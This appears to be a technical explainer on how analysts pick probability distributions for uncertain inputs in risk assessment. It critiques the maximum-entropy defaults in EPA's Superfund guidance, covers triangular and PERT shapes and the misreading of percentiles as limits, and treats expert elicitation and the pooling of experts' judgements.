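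The records don't establish that 0.7 percent of containers lose more than half their contents either. If nine in ten containers lose nothing and the tenth loses everything, the average loss is still 10 percent, but a tenth of the containers lose more than half. Other distributions with the same limits and mean put that share anywhere from zero to almost 20 percent. Jaynes's rule selects 0.7 percent as the least committal value in that range, but it doesn't rule out the others.

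### EPA's table of preliminary distributions

Table B-1 of EPA's RAGS lists "preliminary distributions" for seven states of knowledge. The first two columns below reproduce that table, and the last shows the distribution that the derivation gives for the same information.

| Information | EPA's distribution | Maximum-entropy result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum, maximum | Uniform | Uniform |
| Minimum, most likely value, maximum | Triangular | None, or the uniform |
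| Minimum, maximum, two shape parameters, scale | Beta | Beta, but the parameters already specify it |
| Mean, standard deviation | Normal | Normal, if negative values are possible |
| Average rate at which events occur | Exponential | Exponential, for the time between events |
| Minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation | Johnson S_B or lognormal | exp(−λ₁x − λ₂x²) between the limits |
| Shape parameter, scale | Gamma | Gamma, but the parameters already specify it |

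EPA states in a footnote that the table is based "in part" on maximum entropy. The qualification is necessary because only the uniform, normal and exponential rows match ordinary facts about a quantity to the distribution that maximum entropy selects. The beta and gamma rows are circular, since an analyst who knows the shape parameters of a beta distribution has already chosen a beta distribution. Maximum entropy does produce these families, but from facts that analysts seldom know directly, such as the average logarithm of the quantity. The beta row also lists five numbers, although EPA's own parameter table defines the distribution with four.

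The triangular distribution is not a maximum-entropy solution. A most likely value isn't the average of any function gₖ, so it cannot enter the derivation as a constraint. An analyst could match the minimum, maximum and most likely value by adding a tiny bump to a uniform distribution at the most likely value. The entropy gets closer to that of the uniform as the bump shrinks, so no distribution has the highest entropy unless the analyst accepts the uniform itself, where every value ties for most likely. The entropy of a triangular distribution is 0.19 nats lower than that of the uniform, wherever the peak is. Using a triangular distribution assumes that the density falls in straight lines to zero at both limits.

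The row for a minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation is wrong for a different reason. The maximum-entropy distribution for these constraints must have an exponent that is quadratic in x, which usually makes it a normal curve cut off at the two limits. The lognormal distribution does not have this form, and it has no maximum, so it doesn't satisfy the constraints. The Johnson S_B distribution, which EPA describes as a four-parameter lognormal, stays within both limits, but its exponent isn't quadratic in x either.

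Suppose the container losses have a standard deviation of 10 percent as well as a mean of 10 percent. The maximum-entropy solution is then practically the same truncated exponential as before, because that distribution already had a standard deviation of 9.98 percent. It puts 9.5 percent of the probability on losses below 1 percent and has a 99.9th percentile of 69 percent. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation puts only 0.9 percent of the probability on losses below 1 percent, has a 99.9th percentile of 93 percent, and gives a small probability to losses above 100 percent. With a standard deviation of 20 percent, the maximum-entropy density would fall as losses increase from 0 and then rise again towards 100 percent. Few assessors would expect a body weight or a drinking rate to behave like that, so EPA may have had good practical reasons to choose other shapes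 for this row, but those reasons don't come from maximum entropy.

Even the normal row needs care, since most exposure inputs can't be negative. The normal curve fitted earlier to nine invented concentrations has a 99th percentile of 30. If the analyst adds the constraint that concentrations can't be negative, the solution is a normal curve cut off at zero, with its parameters adjusted to keep the same mean and standard deviation, and its 99th percentile is 35. If a nonnegative quantity has no upper limit and its standard deviation exceeds its mean, no maximum-entropy distribution exists. The lognormal curve that EPA fitted to soil ingestion meets both conditions.

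In the text that introduces the table, EPA suggests an exponential distribution for someone who knows a mean and a percentile. An exponential has only one parameter, so the mean alone determines every percentile. If the mean is 10, the 95th percentile must be about 30, and an analyst who knows that it is 50 has to ignore that fact. Applying maximum entropy to both facts gives a density that declines exponentially up to 50, jumps to about 40 times its value just below 50, and then declines exponentially again. This distribution matches both facts, but it is hard to believe that any real concentration or intake follows it.

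### What preliminary distributions are for

EPA recommends these distributions for an early sensitivity analysis, not for calculating risk. The assessor can set them up from information already available and run a one-dimensional simulation to find which inputs affect the result enough to justify more work. EPA writes that the goal of this analysis is not necessarily to evaluate risks or set cleanup goals. Its advice to run the simulation separately for each candidate shape also applies at this stage.

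This is a sensible use for a crude distribution, because a mistake in screening usually does less harm than one in the final estimate. But the choice of default affects which inputs appear important. A uniform distribution from 0 to 100 has a variance of 833, while the truncated exponential with a mean of 10 has a variance of about 100. In a roughly linear model, an analyst who used only the limits for the leaking containers would rate this input more than eight times as important as an analyst who also used the mean would. Overstating an input's importance leads to unnecessary research. Limits that are too narrow are more dangerous, because the assessor may replace an influential input with a single number and never return to it.

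EPA also warns in the footnote that a maximum-entropy distribution is credible only if the information behind it is accurate and unbiased. The derivation treats each constraint as exact, and small errors can have large effects on the tail. With an average loss from the containers of 10 percent, the probability of a loss above 50 percent is 0.7 percent. If the true average were 20 percent, that probability would be 8.3 percent, and if it were 5 percent, about 0.005 percent. The upper limit matters much less here, because lowering it from 100 to 60 percent would reduce the probability only from 0.7 to 0.5 percent. An analyst who has estimated the mean from a few measurements should therefore repeat the calculation with several values of the mean.

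Another problem is that EPA allows the defaults to represent either variability or uncertainty. It says, for instance, that a uniform distribution based on a minimum and a maximum would represent variability "(or parameter uncertainty)". Jaynes's argument supports using them only for uncertainty, because it concerns what an analyst should believe. An analyst's ignorance about the containers does not make their losses vary in any particular way. The 0.7 percent figure can be a degree of belief that one container chosen at random loses more than half its contents, but it isn't an estimate that 7 in every 1,000 containers do.

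Ferson and colleagues criticize the maximum-entropy method but acknowledge that its proponents do not claim to describe actual variability. They also agree that it is the best way to represent ignorance in a single distribution, though they deny that a single distribution can represent ignorance fully.

The same formula can also be justified by evidence about the process that generates the data. EPA explains that the time between independent events follows an exponential distribution if the events occur at a constant average rate. An assessor with evidence of such a process has a reason to expect real waiting times to follow that curve, while one who knows only their average can use it as a default but lacks that reason. An assessor who writes only "exponential, mean 10" has not shown which justification applies.

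### Table B-4

Table B-4, later in the same appendix, extends EPA's advice to a wider range of situations, sorted by how much information the assessor has. With a large enough set of raw data, or at least six percentiles, the assessor can consider many shapes and should preferably fit them by maximum likelihood. With three to five statistics, the assessor looks for the curve that minimises the average percentage error. With two, the assessor chooses a two-parameter distribution that matches both exactly. For a single statistic, EPA recommends only case-by-case expert judgement.

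Tables B-1 and B-4 do not always agree on which distribution to use. If an analyst knows the mean and standard deviation of a non-negative quantity, Table B-1 gives a normal distribution, but in Table B-4 EPA recommends a lognormal, gamma or Weibull. For the nine concentrations, switching from the normal to a gamma or lognormal raises the 99th percentile from 30 to about 40. If the analyst knows only the mean time between events, Table B-1 gives an exponential distribution, but in Table B-4 EPA tells the analyst to consult expert judgement.

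The later table makes more sense for most exposure inputs. An assessor who has seen many sets of environmental data knows that concentrations are positive and usually skewed to the right. A maximum-entropy calculation that uses only the mean and standard deviation leaves out this information. EPA calls the recommendations in Table B-4 preliminary strategies and "not steadfast rules", and says it does not mean to discourage alternatives.

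### Use outside the Superfund guidance

Assessors were using maximum entropy for exposure inputs before EPA wrote RAGS. In 1994, Lee and Wright published a paper on using what they called maximum-entropy inference to derive distributions for human exposure factors, the quantities that determine how much of a pollutant a person takes in.

SKB, the company responsible for Sweden's nuclear waste, commissioned a review of methods for choosing inputs to its models of underground repositories. In its previous assessments, SKB had given most inputs a reasonable value with probability 0.9 and a pessimistic value with probability 0.1. Maximum entropy would have given each value a probability of 0.5 if SKB had known only that there were two possible values. The 0.9 therefore rests on a judgement that the reasonable value is much more likely.

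Mishra (2002), in *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models*, recommends maximum entropy to SKB as a systematic alternative to ad hoc assumptions. He gives the example of an analyst who knows only two limits and chooses a triangular distribution with its peak halfway between them. The data do not support that peak, so the uniform distribution is the right choice.

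Mishra then reproduces a table from a 1987 textbook by Harr, which has some of the same errors as EPA's. Harr also assigns the triangular distribution to a minimum, maximum and mode. For a range, mean and standard deviation, he gives the beta distribution, where EPA gives the Johnson S_B or lognormal. Neither choice maximises entropy. Ferson and colleagues make a similar error in a figure caption, which describes the solution for a minimum, maximum and mean as generally a beta distribution, although the derivation gives a truncated exponential.

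Harr's table also assigns the Poisson distribution to a known average number of events. But if only the average is known, the maximum-entropy distribution for a count k that can be 0, 1, 2 or any higher whole number is the geometric, with probability proportional to exp(−λk). If the average is one event a year, the geometric distribution gives a 3.1 percent probability of five or more events in a year, while the Poisson gives 0.4 percent. The Poisson is correct if the events are independent and occur at a constant rate, but an analyst has to know that in addition to the average.

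These mistakes matter because analysts may use such a table to avoid unsupported assumptions. Someone who takes a triangular or Poisson distribution from it and cites maximum entropy is making an assumption without knowing it. The analyst can check fairly easily by writing down the constraints, putting them into the general formula and seeing whether the proposed distribution has the right exponent.

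For models with many uncertain inputs, Mishra describes a two-step procedure from Helton (1993) that resembles EPA's use of preliminary distributions. The analyst first gives every input a uniform distribution, or a log-uniform one (uniform in the logarithm) if its range is very wide, and then studies the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty in the result. The choice between the two shapes matters because maximum entropy gives different distributions depending on whether the analyst works with the quantity or its logarithm.

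Mishra also cites Hoffman's 1996 finding that an input's shape makes very little difference if its relative standard deviation is no more than about 30 percent. Maximum-entropy defaults often exceed that level. The relative standard deviation is always 58 percent for a uniform distribution that starts at zero and 100 percent for an exponential distribution.

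## Uniform and triangular distributions built from two or three numbers

A uniform distribution needs only a minimum and a maximum. A triangular distribution also needs a most likely value, the mode. Analysts often use these distributions for unmeasured quantities because an engineer or plant manager can usually supply the numbers without knowing statistics. The numbers are also easy to challenge. Someone who has seen a repair take longer than the stated maximum can say so, but few people could dispute a Weibull distribution's shape parameter.

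In its Superfund guidance, EPA calls both shapes "rough" models that reflect limited information. It considers them unlikely to arise from any chemical or biological process, but accepts them because they match what the assessor knows. Its examples are the ventilation rate of a house for the uniform and the size of shower droplets for the triangular. *On the use of the beta distribution in probabilistic resource assessments* (2011) attributes the triangular's popularity to its simple mathematics and easily specified parameters, but objects that hardly any real process follows it.

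### Formulas

For a uniform distribution with minimum a and maximum b:

- Density: 1/(b − a) between a and b
- Mean: (a + b)/2
- Variance: (b − a)²/12
- Value at cumulative probability p: a + p(b − a)

This is the maximum-entropy solution for an analyst who knows only the limits.

The density of a triangular distribution with mode m rises in a straight line from zero at a to a height of 2/(b − a) at m, then falls in a straight line to zero at b:

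- Density for x between a and m: 2(x − a)/[(b − a)(m − a)]
- Density for x between m and b: 2(b − x)/[(b − a)(b − m)]
- Mean: (a + m + b)/3
- Variance: (a² + m² + b² − am − ab − mb)/18
- Value at p, if p is at most (m − a)/(b − a): a + √[p(b − a)(m − a)]
- Value at p, if p is larger: b − √[(1 − p)(b − a)(b − m)]

The main alternative comes from PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique, a method for scheduling projects. The PERT distribution uses the same three numbers but replaces the triangle with a smooth beta curve, whose two shape parameters are

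α = 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and β = 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a)

The PERT distribution has a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6, so the mode counts four times as much as either limit. Its variance is (mean − a)(b − mean)/7. There is no simple formula for its percentiles, but a spreadsheet can find the percentile of the corresponding beta distribution between 0 and 1. The analyst then multiplies that value by b − a and adds a.

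The classical PERT method has the same mean as the beta curve but sets the standard deviation to (b − a)/6. For a symmetric distribution from 0 to 100, that gives 16.7, compared with 18.9 for the beta curve. An analyst who reports "PERT" should therefore say which version was used.

The log-uniform distribution has a triangular counterpart, the log-triangular, which Mishra suggests for ranges that cover several powers of ten. For a range of 1 to 1,000, the median of a log-uniform distribution is about 32, compared with about 500 for a uniform one. Neither log distribution allows a minimum of zero.

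### A repair time with an uncertain maximum

Suppose a factory is installing a new type of pump and has no repair records for it. An engineer thinks a repair will most likely take 10 hours but could take anywhere from almost no time to 100 hours. The triangular distribution with these values has a mean of (0 + 10 + 100)/3 = 36.7 hours and a 95th percentile of 100 − √(0.05 × 100 × 90) = 78.8 hours.

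A colleague agrees about the minimum and the most likely value but thinks a missing part could make a repair take 200 hours. The table shows how each distribution changes.

| Distribution | Maximum (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 100 | 36.7 | 22.5 | 78.8 |
| Triangular | 200 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 156.4 |
| PERT | 100 | 23.3 | 16.0 | 54.2 |
| PERT | 200 | 40.0 | 30.2 | 99.6 |

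Doubling the maximum nearly doubles the triangular distribution's mean and 95th percentile. Doubling the most likely value to 20 hours while keeping the maximum at 100 would raise the mean only to 40 and the 95th percentile only to 80. Both statistics depend mostly on the maximum, which is the value the engineer has the least experience of.

PERT reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Each extra hour on the maximum adds 20 minutes to the triangular mean and 10 minutes to the PERT mean, but the 95th percentile under PERT still rises by 84 percent. PERT also gives much shorter repair times from the same three numbers, with a median of about 20 hours compared with 33 under the triangular distribution. The engineer's answers don't show which is closer to the truth, because a mode doesn't determine how much probability lies on either side of it.

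Both shapes also restrict the mean. If the limits are 0 and 100, a triangular distribution can't have a mean below 33.3 and a PERT distribution can't have one below 16.7. Neither could represent the losses from the leaking containers in the previous section, which averaged 10 percent. An analyst who entered that average as the most likely value of a triangular distribution would more than triple the average loss.

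### Percentiles and sample extremes mistaken for limits

The a and b in these formulas are limits that the quantity can never pass. EpiX Analytics, a risk consultancy, warns that they can be very hard to estimate and suggests instead asking an expert for practical bounds and the chance of exceeding them. Those bounds are percentiles, so entering them as a and b is an error.

Suppose an expert's beliefs about the pump follow the triangular distribution with limits of 0 and 100 and a mode of 10. Asked for a range that leaves a 5 percent chance on each side, the expert answers 7.1 to 78.8 hours. If the analyst treats those numbers as limits, the 95th percentile falls from 78.8 to 63.1 hours and the variance falls by 46 percent. Repairs longer than 78.8 hours, which the expert thought had a 1 in 20 chance, become impossible. This error adds to any overconfidence in the expert's range.

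Keefer and Bodily (1983), in *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables*, give two equations that recover the true limits from the mode and the 5th and 95th percentiles, x₅ and x₉₅:

(x₅ − a)² = 0.05(b − a)(m − a)

(b − x₉₅)² = 0.05(b − a)(b − m)

Each equation sets the area of one tail of the triangle equal to 0.05. For the 10th and 90th percentiles, the analyst replaces 0.05 with 0.10. The equations have exactly one solution whenever the mode lies between the two percentiles, and a spreadsheet can find it by repeated substitution:

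1. Start with the percentiles themselves as a and b, here 7.1 and 78.8.
2. Calculate x₅ − √[0.05(b − a)(m − a)] and x₉₅ + √[0.05(b − a)(b − m)], which gives 3.8 and 94.5.
3. Use these as the new a and b and calculate again, which gives 1.8 and 98.4, then 0.8 and 99.4, and eventually 0 and 100.

The solution may be physically impossible. If the expert had given a 5th percentile of 1 hour and a 95th of 80, the equations would put the minimum at about −9 hours. No triangular distribution that starts at zero or above would fit the expert's three answers, so the analyst would need to choose a different shape or talk to the expert again.

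The 5th and 95th percentiles of a uniform distribution enclose nine-tenths of its range, so the analyst finds the minimum and maximum by moving each percentile outward by one-eighteenth of the distance between them. Using the percentiles themselves as the endpoints would make the variance 19 percent too low.

Some software makes the correction automatically. *Triangular Distribution* and *BetaPERT Distribution*, two manual pages for the simulation program GoldSim, describe a checkbox that lets the user enter the 10th and 90th percentiles instead of the limits. A user who overlooks it will make the error described above. Replacing the mode with the median causes a different problem. According to *Triangular10 50 90*, in the documentation for the modelling program Analytica, the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles often fit two different triangular distributions and sometimes infinitely many, and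 the program picks one.

Analysts make a similar mistake when they use the smallest and largest values in a sample as limits. On average, 2/(n + 1) of the population lies outside the range of n independent observations, or 20 percent for a sample of nine. The largest of the nine invented concentrations used earlier was 27 micrograms per litre. If concentrations were uniformly distributed between zero and an unknown maximum, an unbiased estimate of that maximum would be 27 × 10/9 = 30 micrograms per litre. The sample can't rule out a long right tail, which could put the maximum far higher.

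EPA had to set a maximum by judgement in its soil-ingestion example. After excluding children who habitually eat soil, it chose 300 mg a day as a plausible maximum for an empirical distribution, because the reported values rose only from 186 mg at the 90th percentile to 225 mg at the 99th. EPA's beta curve for the same example has a maximum of 364 mg.

### How the default shapes perform in comparisons

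Keefer and Bodily tested simple approximations on 78 beta distributions with many different shapes. For each distribution, they supplied the exact limits, mode or percentiles, as if an expert had answered perfectly, and compared the resulting mean and variance with the true values. The table gives the average size of the error.

| Method | Error in mean | Error in variance |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular, from true limits and mode | 95.5% | 1,040% |
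| Classical PERT formulas, from true limits and mode | 41.7% | 549% |
| Triangular, with 5th and 95th percentiles treated as limits | 0.27% | 54.2% |
| Triangular, with limits solved from 5th and 95th percentiles | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Two triangles joined at the median | 1.2% | 4.1% |
| Three weighted points | 0.02% | 0.46% |

The very large errors in the first two rows come partly from the choice of test cases. In the worst case for the mean, the beta distribution has limits of 0 and 1 but puts almost 99 percent of its probability below 0.1. A triangular distribution with its maximum at 1 then has a mean more than ten times too high. Few experts asked for a realistic maximum would answer 1 in that case, so the averages probably overstate the error in ordinary use. They still show that using a correct absolute limit can cause as much error as misreading a percentile, because the limit may lie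 far beyond any value likely to occur.

In the third row, the mean is almost exactly right, but the variance is less than half what it should be. The accurate mean may be why analysts don't notice when they have misread percentiles as limits.

The best method in the table replaces the triangle with three values, giving the 5th percentile a probability of 0.185, the median 0.63 and the 95th percentile 0.185. For the pump, whose median repair time is 32.9 hours, this gives a mean of 36.6 and a variance of 499, against true values of 36.7 and 506. Keefer and Bodily caution against using the method for very skewed quantities. For a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, it understates the variance by 37 percent. It also never produces a value above the 95th percentile, so it is a poor choice for an input whose extremes matter.

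Later work also favours the median. *Determining the Accuracy of the Triangular and PERT Distributions* compares the two shapes with other distributions that have the same limits and mode, and finds significant errors in both. Distributions specified by a median tend to fit better than those specified by a mode. *Triangular approximations for continuous random variables in risk analysis* (2002) also uses the median, together with the 5th and 95th percentiles.

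An analyst with a few measurements can also use a Parzen kernel distribution, which places a small smooth curve around each observation and adds the curves together. Richardson, Outlaw and Schumann (2010) recommend it in *Kernal Density Functions To Estimate Parameters To Simulate Stochastic Variables*, where they simulated how well several distributions approximate an input whose true distribution is unknown. The method can't be used when there are no observations.

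### Advice for analysts with no data

In *A Tutorial on How to Select Simulation Input Probability Distributions*, which draws on his widely used simulation textbook, Law (2016) recommends a triangular distribution when no data exist, for instance because the system has not been built yet. He advises asking specialists for their most optimistic, most pessimistic and most likely estimates of the time a task will take. He defines the optimistic and pessimistic estimates as an interval that contains the true time with probability "close to 1", but does not say how close. Treating an interval with probability 0.90 as the full range halves the variance, so an analyst who follows this advice should ask for an interval with a specific probability.

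Law also shows why a rough distribution may be better than a single number. In the example, jobs arrive at a machine every minute on average, and each takes 0.99 minutes on average. If both times follow exponential distributions, the average wait in the queue is about 98 minutes. If the analyst replaces both distributions with their means, no job waits, because each one finishes before the next arrives.

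The shape of the distribution also matters. In another of Law's examples, a Weibull distribution best fit 200 measured service times and gave an average wait of 4.36 minutes, while a normal distribution fitted to the same data gave 6.04 minutes.

A triangular distribution can give badly wrong results in such a model. Suppose jobs still arrive at random, one per minute on average, and service times are triangular with a minimum of 0, a mode of 0.27 and a maximum of 2.7 minutes. The mean is again 0.99, and standard queueing theory gives an average wait of about 67 minutes. If the specialist had given a maximum of 2.8 minutes instead of 2.7, the mean service time would exceed one minute and the queue would grow without limit.

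### The case for using them in screening

Defenders of uniform and triangular distributions can reply that most inputs affect the result much less. An input that hardly affects the result doesn't need a more refined distribution, so a rough shape is enough for the screening runs that EPA recommends.

Suppose the factory wants to know its total downtime in a year, which is the pump's repair time plus other delays with a mean of 500 hours and a variance of 20,000. If the triangular distribution for repair time has a maximum of 100 hours, the pump accounts for 2.5 percent of the total variance. Assuming the total is roughly normal, its 95th percentile is about 772 hours. Raising the pump's maximum to 200 hours increases its share of the variance to 9.6 percent and the 95th percentile of the total to about 815 hours. The disagreement about the maximum therefore matters if the factory can tolerate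 only 800 hours of downtime, but not if it can tolerate 1,000.

The reply is sound if the analyst tests the input with the widest defensible limits, because narrow limits can hide an influential input. Misreading percentiles as limits can also hide one, because it shrinks the input's variance. EPA sets no numerical threshold for deciding that an input is unimportant. It warns that a highly skewed input may contribute more to the highest risks than to the risk distribution as a whole, so the analyst should check the input's effect on the percentile used for the decision as well as its share of the variance.

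## Distributions and parameters taken from experts

A rough triangular distribution isn't good enough for an input that strongly affects the result. If nobody has measured that input, the analyst can ask specialists for a distribution. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this. An interviewer asks a specialist how probable different values are, and records the answers and the reasons for them.

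Defenders of expert elicitation argue that specialists know things that are missing from the published data. M. Granger Morgan, a policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gives an example from his own interviews in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*. He usually brings a junior colleague who has just reviewed the literature and points out when an answer conflicts with some group's results. Sometimes the expert has forgotten those results, but more often the expert knows them and distrusts how the group calibrates its instrument. An analyst who simply fitted a curve to the published numbers would have no reason to discount them.

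Another argument, made in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), is that essentially every part of scientific work requires judgment, so scientists should exercise it as carefully and objectively as they can. A written distribution also gives critics something specific to dispute, and an analyst can revise it when measurements arrive.

### When EPA sends an assessor to an expert

EPA's Superfund guidance contains a flow chart for inputs that vary across a population. The assessor first checks whether the input is influential, and uses a health-protective point estimate if it is not. For an influential input, the assessor asks whether enough data exist or can be collected. If not, the assessor asks whether the input is "amenable to expert judgment". If it is, the assessor elicits a distribution from experts and presents it in the work plan. Otherwise, the chart's only remaining option is the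 health-protective point estimate.

This is strange, because an important input that nobody understands gets the same treatment as one that hardly matters. The single number may be suitably cautious, but the output distribution no longer reflects the input's uncertainty.

EPA's chart for uncertain parameters handles the problem better. If an assessor can neither quantify a parameter's uncertainty nor elicit it from experts, the assessor continues while "acknowledging limits of data". Neither chart explains what makes a quantity suitable for expert judgment.

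EPA cautions that elicited distributions reflect the inferences of individuals or groups "rather than empirical evidence". It suggests treating them as Bayesian priors, starting distributions that the assessor updates with new data. The agency has used elicitation itself and cites work on air quality standards from as early as 1982.

The value of updating depends on how wide the prior is. Suppose an expert describes the average concentration at a site with a lognormal distribution that has a median of 10 micrograms per litre and a 95th percentile of 100. A later survey estimates the average at 40, with a lognormal error whose natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.7. The updated median is a weighted geometric average of 10 and 40, with weights inversely proportional to the variances of the logarithms. The survey gets 80 percent of the weight, so the median rises to 30 and the 95th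 percentile falls to 85.

If the expert had put the 95th percentile at 20, the survey would get only 27 percent of the weight and the median would move only to 14. Much more data can eventually correct an overconfident prior.

### Asking for quantiles before choosing a shape

Analysts first ask experts for quantiles, such as the median and the 95th percentile, because experts can compare them with their experience. Few experts have an intuition for the standard deviation of a logarithm.

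*Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking experts about quantities they might observe directly, and choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject rather than their training in probability. But it reports that almost every choice of method lacks empirical evidence, so an analyst can't assume that a standard protocol has been shown to be more accurate than the alternatives.

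Experts need to state probabilities as numbers because people understand words like "likely" very differently. Among members of the executive committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board, the lowest probability they would call "likely" varied by four orders of magnitude.

Morgan gives an example of an interview, with an imaginary colleague who has often driven to the airport. He first narrows the question to the drive itself, in normal traffic, with no major accident or ice storm. The colleague says the drive could take 45 minutes at most. When Morgan asks if it has ever taken longer, the colleague remembers missing a flight after a 60-minute drive. After another question, the colleague raises the maximum to 65 minutes.

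Morgan next asks for the minimum and then for the probabilities of particular times. The colleague gives a probability of 0.98 that the drive takes less than 60 minutes and 0.65 that it takes more than 40. If the probability is spread evenly between those two times, about half of all drives take longer than 45 minutes. The colleague's first "maximum" was therefore close to the median of the distribution the interview produced.

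Morgan asks for the best estimate last. People who start from one number tend to adjust too little from it, a bias called anchoring, so an early best estimate would probably make the range too narrow. The interviewer also tries to remind the expert of evidence that doesn't come to mind easily, such as the missed flight.

Morgan's opening conditions limit the answers to normal traffic, so a model of travel time on any day must add the effects of accidents and ice storms separately.

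### Fitting a lognormal distribution to two answers

Once the expert has given some quantiles, the analyst looks for a distribution that matches them. A lognormal has two parameters, μ and σ, the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm, so two quantiles determine it:

μ = ln(median)

σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations between the median and the 95th percentile of a normal distribution. If the expert gives a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 100, then μ is 2.303 and σ is 2.303/1.645, or 1.40. The mean is

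exp(μ + σ²/2) = 10 × exp(0.98) ≈ 27

This mean follows from σ and the assumed shape; the expert never stated it. It increases quickly with σ because the formula squares σ inside an exponential. The table shows what happens if the median is right but 100 is a lower percentile than the expert thinks.

| True percentile of the value 100 | σ | Mean | True 95th percentile | True 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
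| 95th | 1.40 | 27 | 100 | 260 |
| 90th | 1.80 | 50 | 190 | 650 |
| 80th | 2.74 | 420 | 900 | 5,800 |

If 100 is really the 80th percentile, the true mean is almost sixteen times the mean the analyst calculated. The true mean is then higher than 91 percent of the distribution, so it depends on rare values that the interview may not have covered.

The choice of shape also matters more when the upper value is a lower percentile. With a median of 10 and a 95th percentile of 100, a Weibull distribution has a mean of 25 and a lognormal has a mean of 27. If 100 is instead the 80th percentile, the Weibull mean is about 120 and the lognormal mean about 420.

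A third answer lets the analyst check the shape. The lognormal in the first row has a 5th percentile of 1. If the expert says 4, no ordinary lognormal can match all three answers. The analyst can accept an imperfect fit and choose the parameters that minimise

Σ [F(qᵢ) − pᵢ]²

where the qᵢ are the stated values, the pᵢ are their stated cumulative probabilities and F is the fitted cumulative distribution. Another option is to shift the lognormal to the right, but matching all three answers would then require a minimum of about 3.6. The expert may know that lower values occur.

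Whichever curve the analyst chooses, it helps to check some of its implications with the expert. An expert who accepted a 95th percentile of 100 may still object to a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding 260.

### How often experts' ranges are too narrow

Researchers can measure overconfidence by asking people for ranges on questions with known answers. If someone gives many ranges and is 98 percent sure that each contains the true value, about 2 percent of the true values should fall outside them. Morgan summarises 21 studies with over 10,000 questions in all and concludes that overconfidence is ubiquitous. In typical results, 20 to 45 percent of the true values fall outside the 98 percent ranges.

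Mistaking an 80th percentile for a 95th is therefore a common error. An expert who did this, and also mistook a 20th percentile for a 5th, would give ranges that miss 40 percent of true values instead of the intended 10 percent.

Some of the people in these studies were not specialists, so the figures may overstate how much experts err in their own field. But specialists can also set ranges that are too narrow, as in Henrion and Fischhoff's 1986 history of speed-of-light measurements, which Morgan also shows. For more than two decades, the uncertainty ranges around the recommended values excluded the best value known today.

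The plant operators mentioned at EPA's 1998 workshop erred in the same direction by leaving release spikes out of their predictions. The spikes made up 20 to 30 percent of the distribution, so if the operators had placed their 95th percentile just below them, it would have been between the true 70th and 80th percentiles.

EPA's workshop report does not record what the assessors asked. The operators may have described normal operation because they thought that was the question. If so, asking whether releases had ever been higher might have revealed the problem. The case is still a useful warning, because people who worked at the plant seem like obvious experts on its releases.

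An analyst can compensate for experts' overconfidence by widening every stated range by a factor taken from past studies. Because the same factor applies to everyone, it makes a well-calibrated expert's ranges too wide.

### Combining two experts

Analysts usually consult several experts, who often disagree. The linear pool averages their probability densities, while the geometric pool multiplies the densities, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. With two experts and equal weights, the two pools are

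linear: f(x) = ½f₁(x) + ½f₂(x)

geometric: f(x) ∝ √[f₁(x) f₂(x)]

Suppose expert A gives the median of 10 and 95th percentile of 100 used above, and expert B gives values ten times as high. Both distributions are lognormal with the same σ.

| Distribution | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | Probability above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10 | 27 | 100 | 0.05% |
| Expert B | 100 | 266 | 1,000 | 5% |
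| Linear pool | 32 | 147 | 610 | 2.5% |
| Geometric pool | 32 | 84 | 316 | 0.7% |

On a logarithmic scale, the linear pool is wider than either expert's distribution because it includes their disagreement. The geometric pool is exactly as wide as each expert's distribution, however far apart the two are. It also lets any single expert rule out values. If A says that values above 500 are impossible, the geometric pool gives them a probability of zero, whatever B thinks.

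The geometric pool has the advantage that, if A and B later agree on what new evidence implies, the analyst gets the same answer whether they update each distribution before pooling or update the pool itself. With a linear pool, the two answers generally differ unless the analyst also changes the weights. But the linear pool is usually safer for a risk model with overconfident experts because its tails are wider.

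Morgan generally prefers to show the range of experts' judgments rather than combine them. He argues that if the experts hold different theories of how something works, the combined distribution may represent nobody's view. He says analysts should definitely not combine distributions that will go into a nonlinear model.

A model that multiplies two independent inputs shows why. Suppose expert A gives the first input the lower distribution in the table and the second input the higher one, while expert B does the reverse. Both experts then expect the product to average 27 × 266, or about 7,100. If an analyst uses the linear pool for each input, both inputs have a mean of 147 and the product averages about 21,500, roughly three times the value both experts expected.

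Running the model once with A's inputs and once with B's avoids this error. The analyst can then average the two outputs if the decision requires a single distribution.

Pooling is also difficult because of how analysts recruit experts. Morgan selects experts to cover all the major schools of thought, not as a statistical sample of the field. If an analyst invites two experts from one school and one from another and weights them equally, the first school gets two-thirds of the probability, even if most of the field belongs to the second.

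### Weighting experts by their answers to known questions

Roger Cooke's Classical Model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. The analyst asks each expert for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the unknown quantity. The test consists of seed questions, which ask for the same percentiles of several quantities from the same field whose true values the analyst knows or will learn later.

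The three percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers. If pᵢ stands for these expected shares, sᵢ for the actual shares and N for the number of seed questions, the analyst calculates

2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and compares the result with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The p-value is the expert's score for statistical accuracy.

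For example, suppose there are ten seed questions, and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in expert A's four intervals. A's statistic is 0.89 and A's score is 0.83. Expert B's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values fall outside B's 90 percent ranges. B's statistic is 15.0 and B's score is 0.002.

The second score, for informativeness, is higher for narrower distributions. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Even if B's distributions are twice as informative as A's, A receives more than 99 percent of the weight because B's accuracy score is so much lower.

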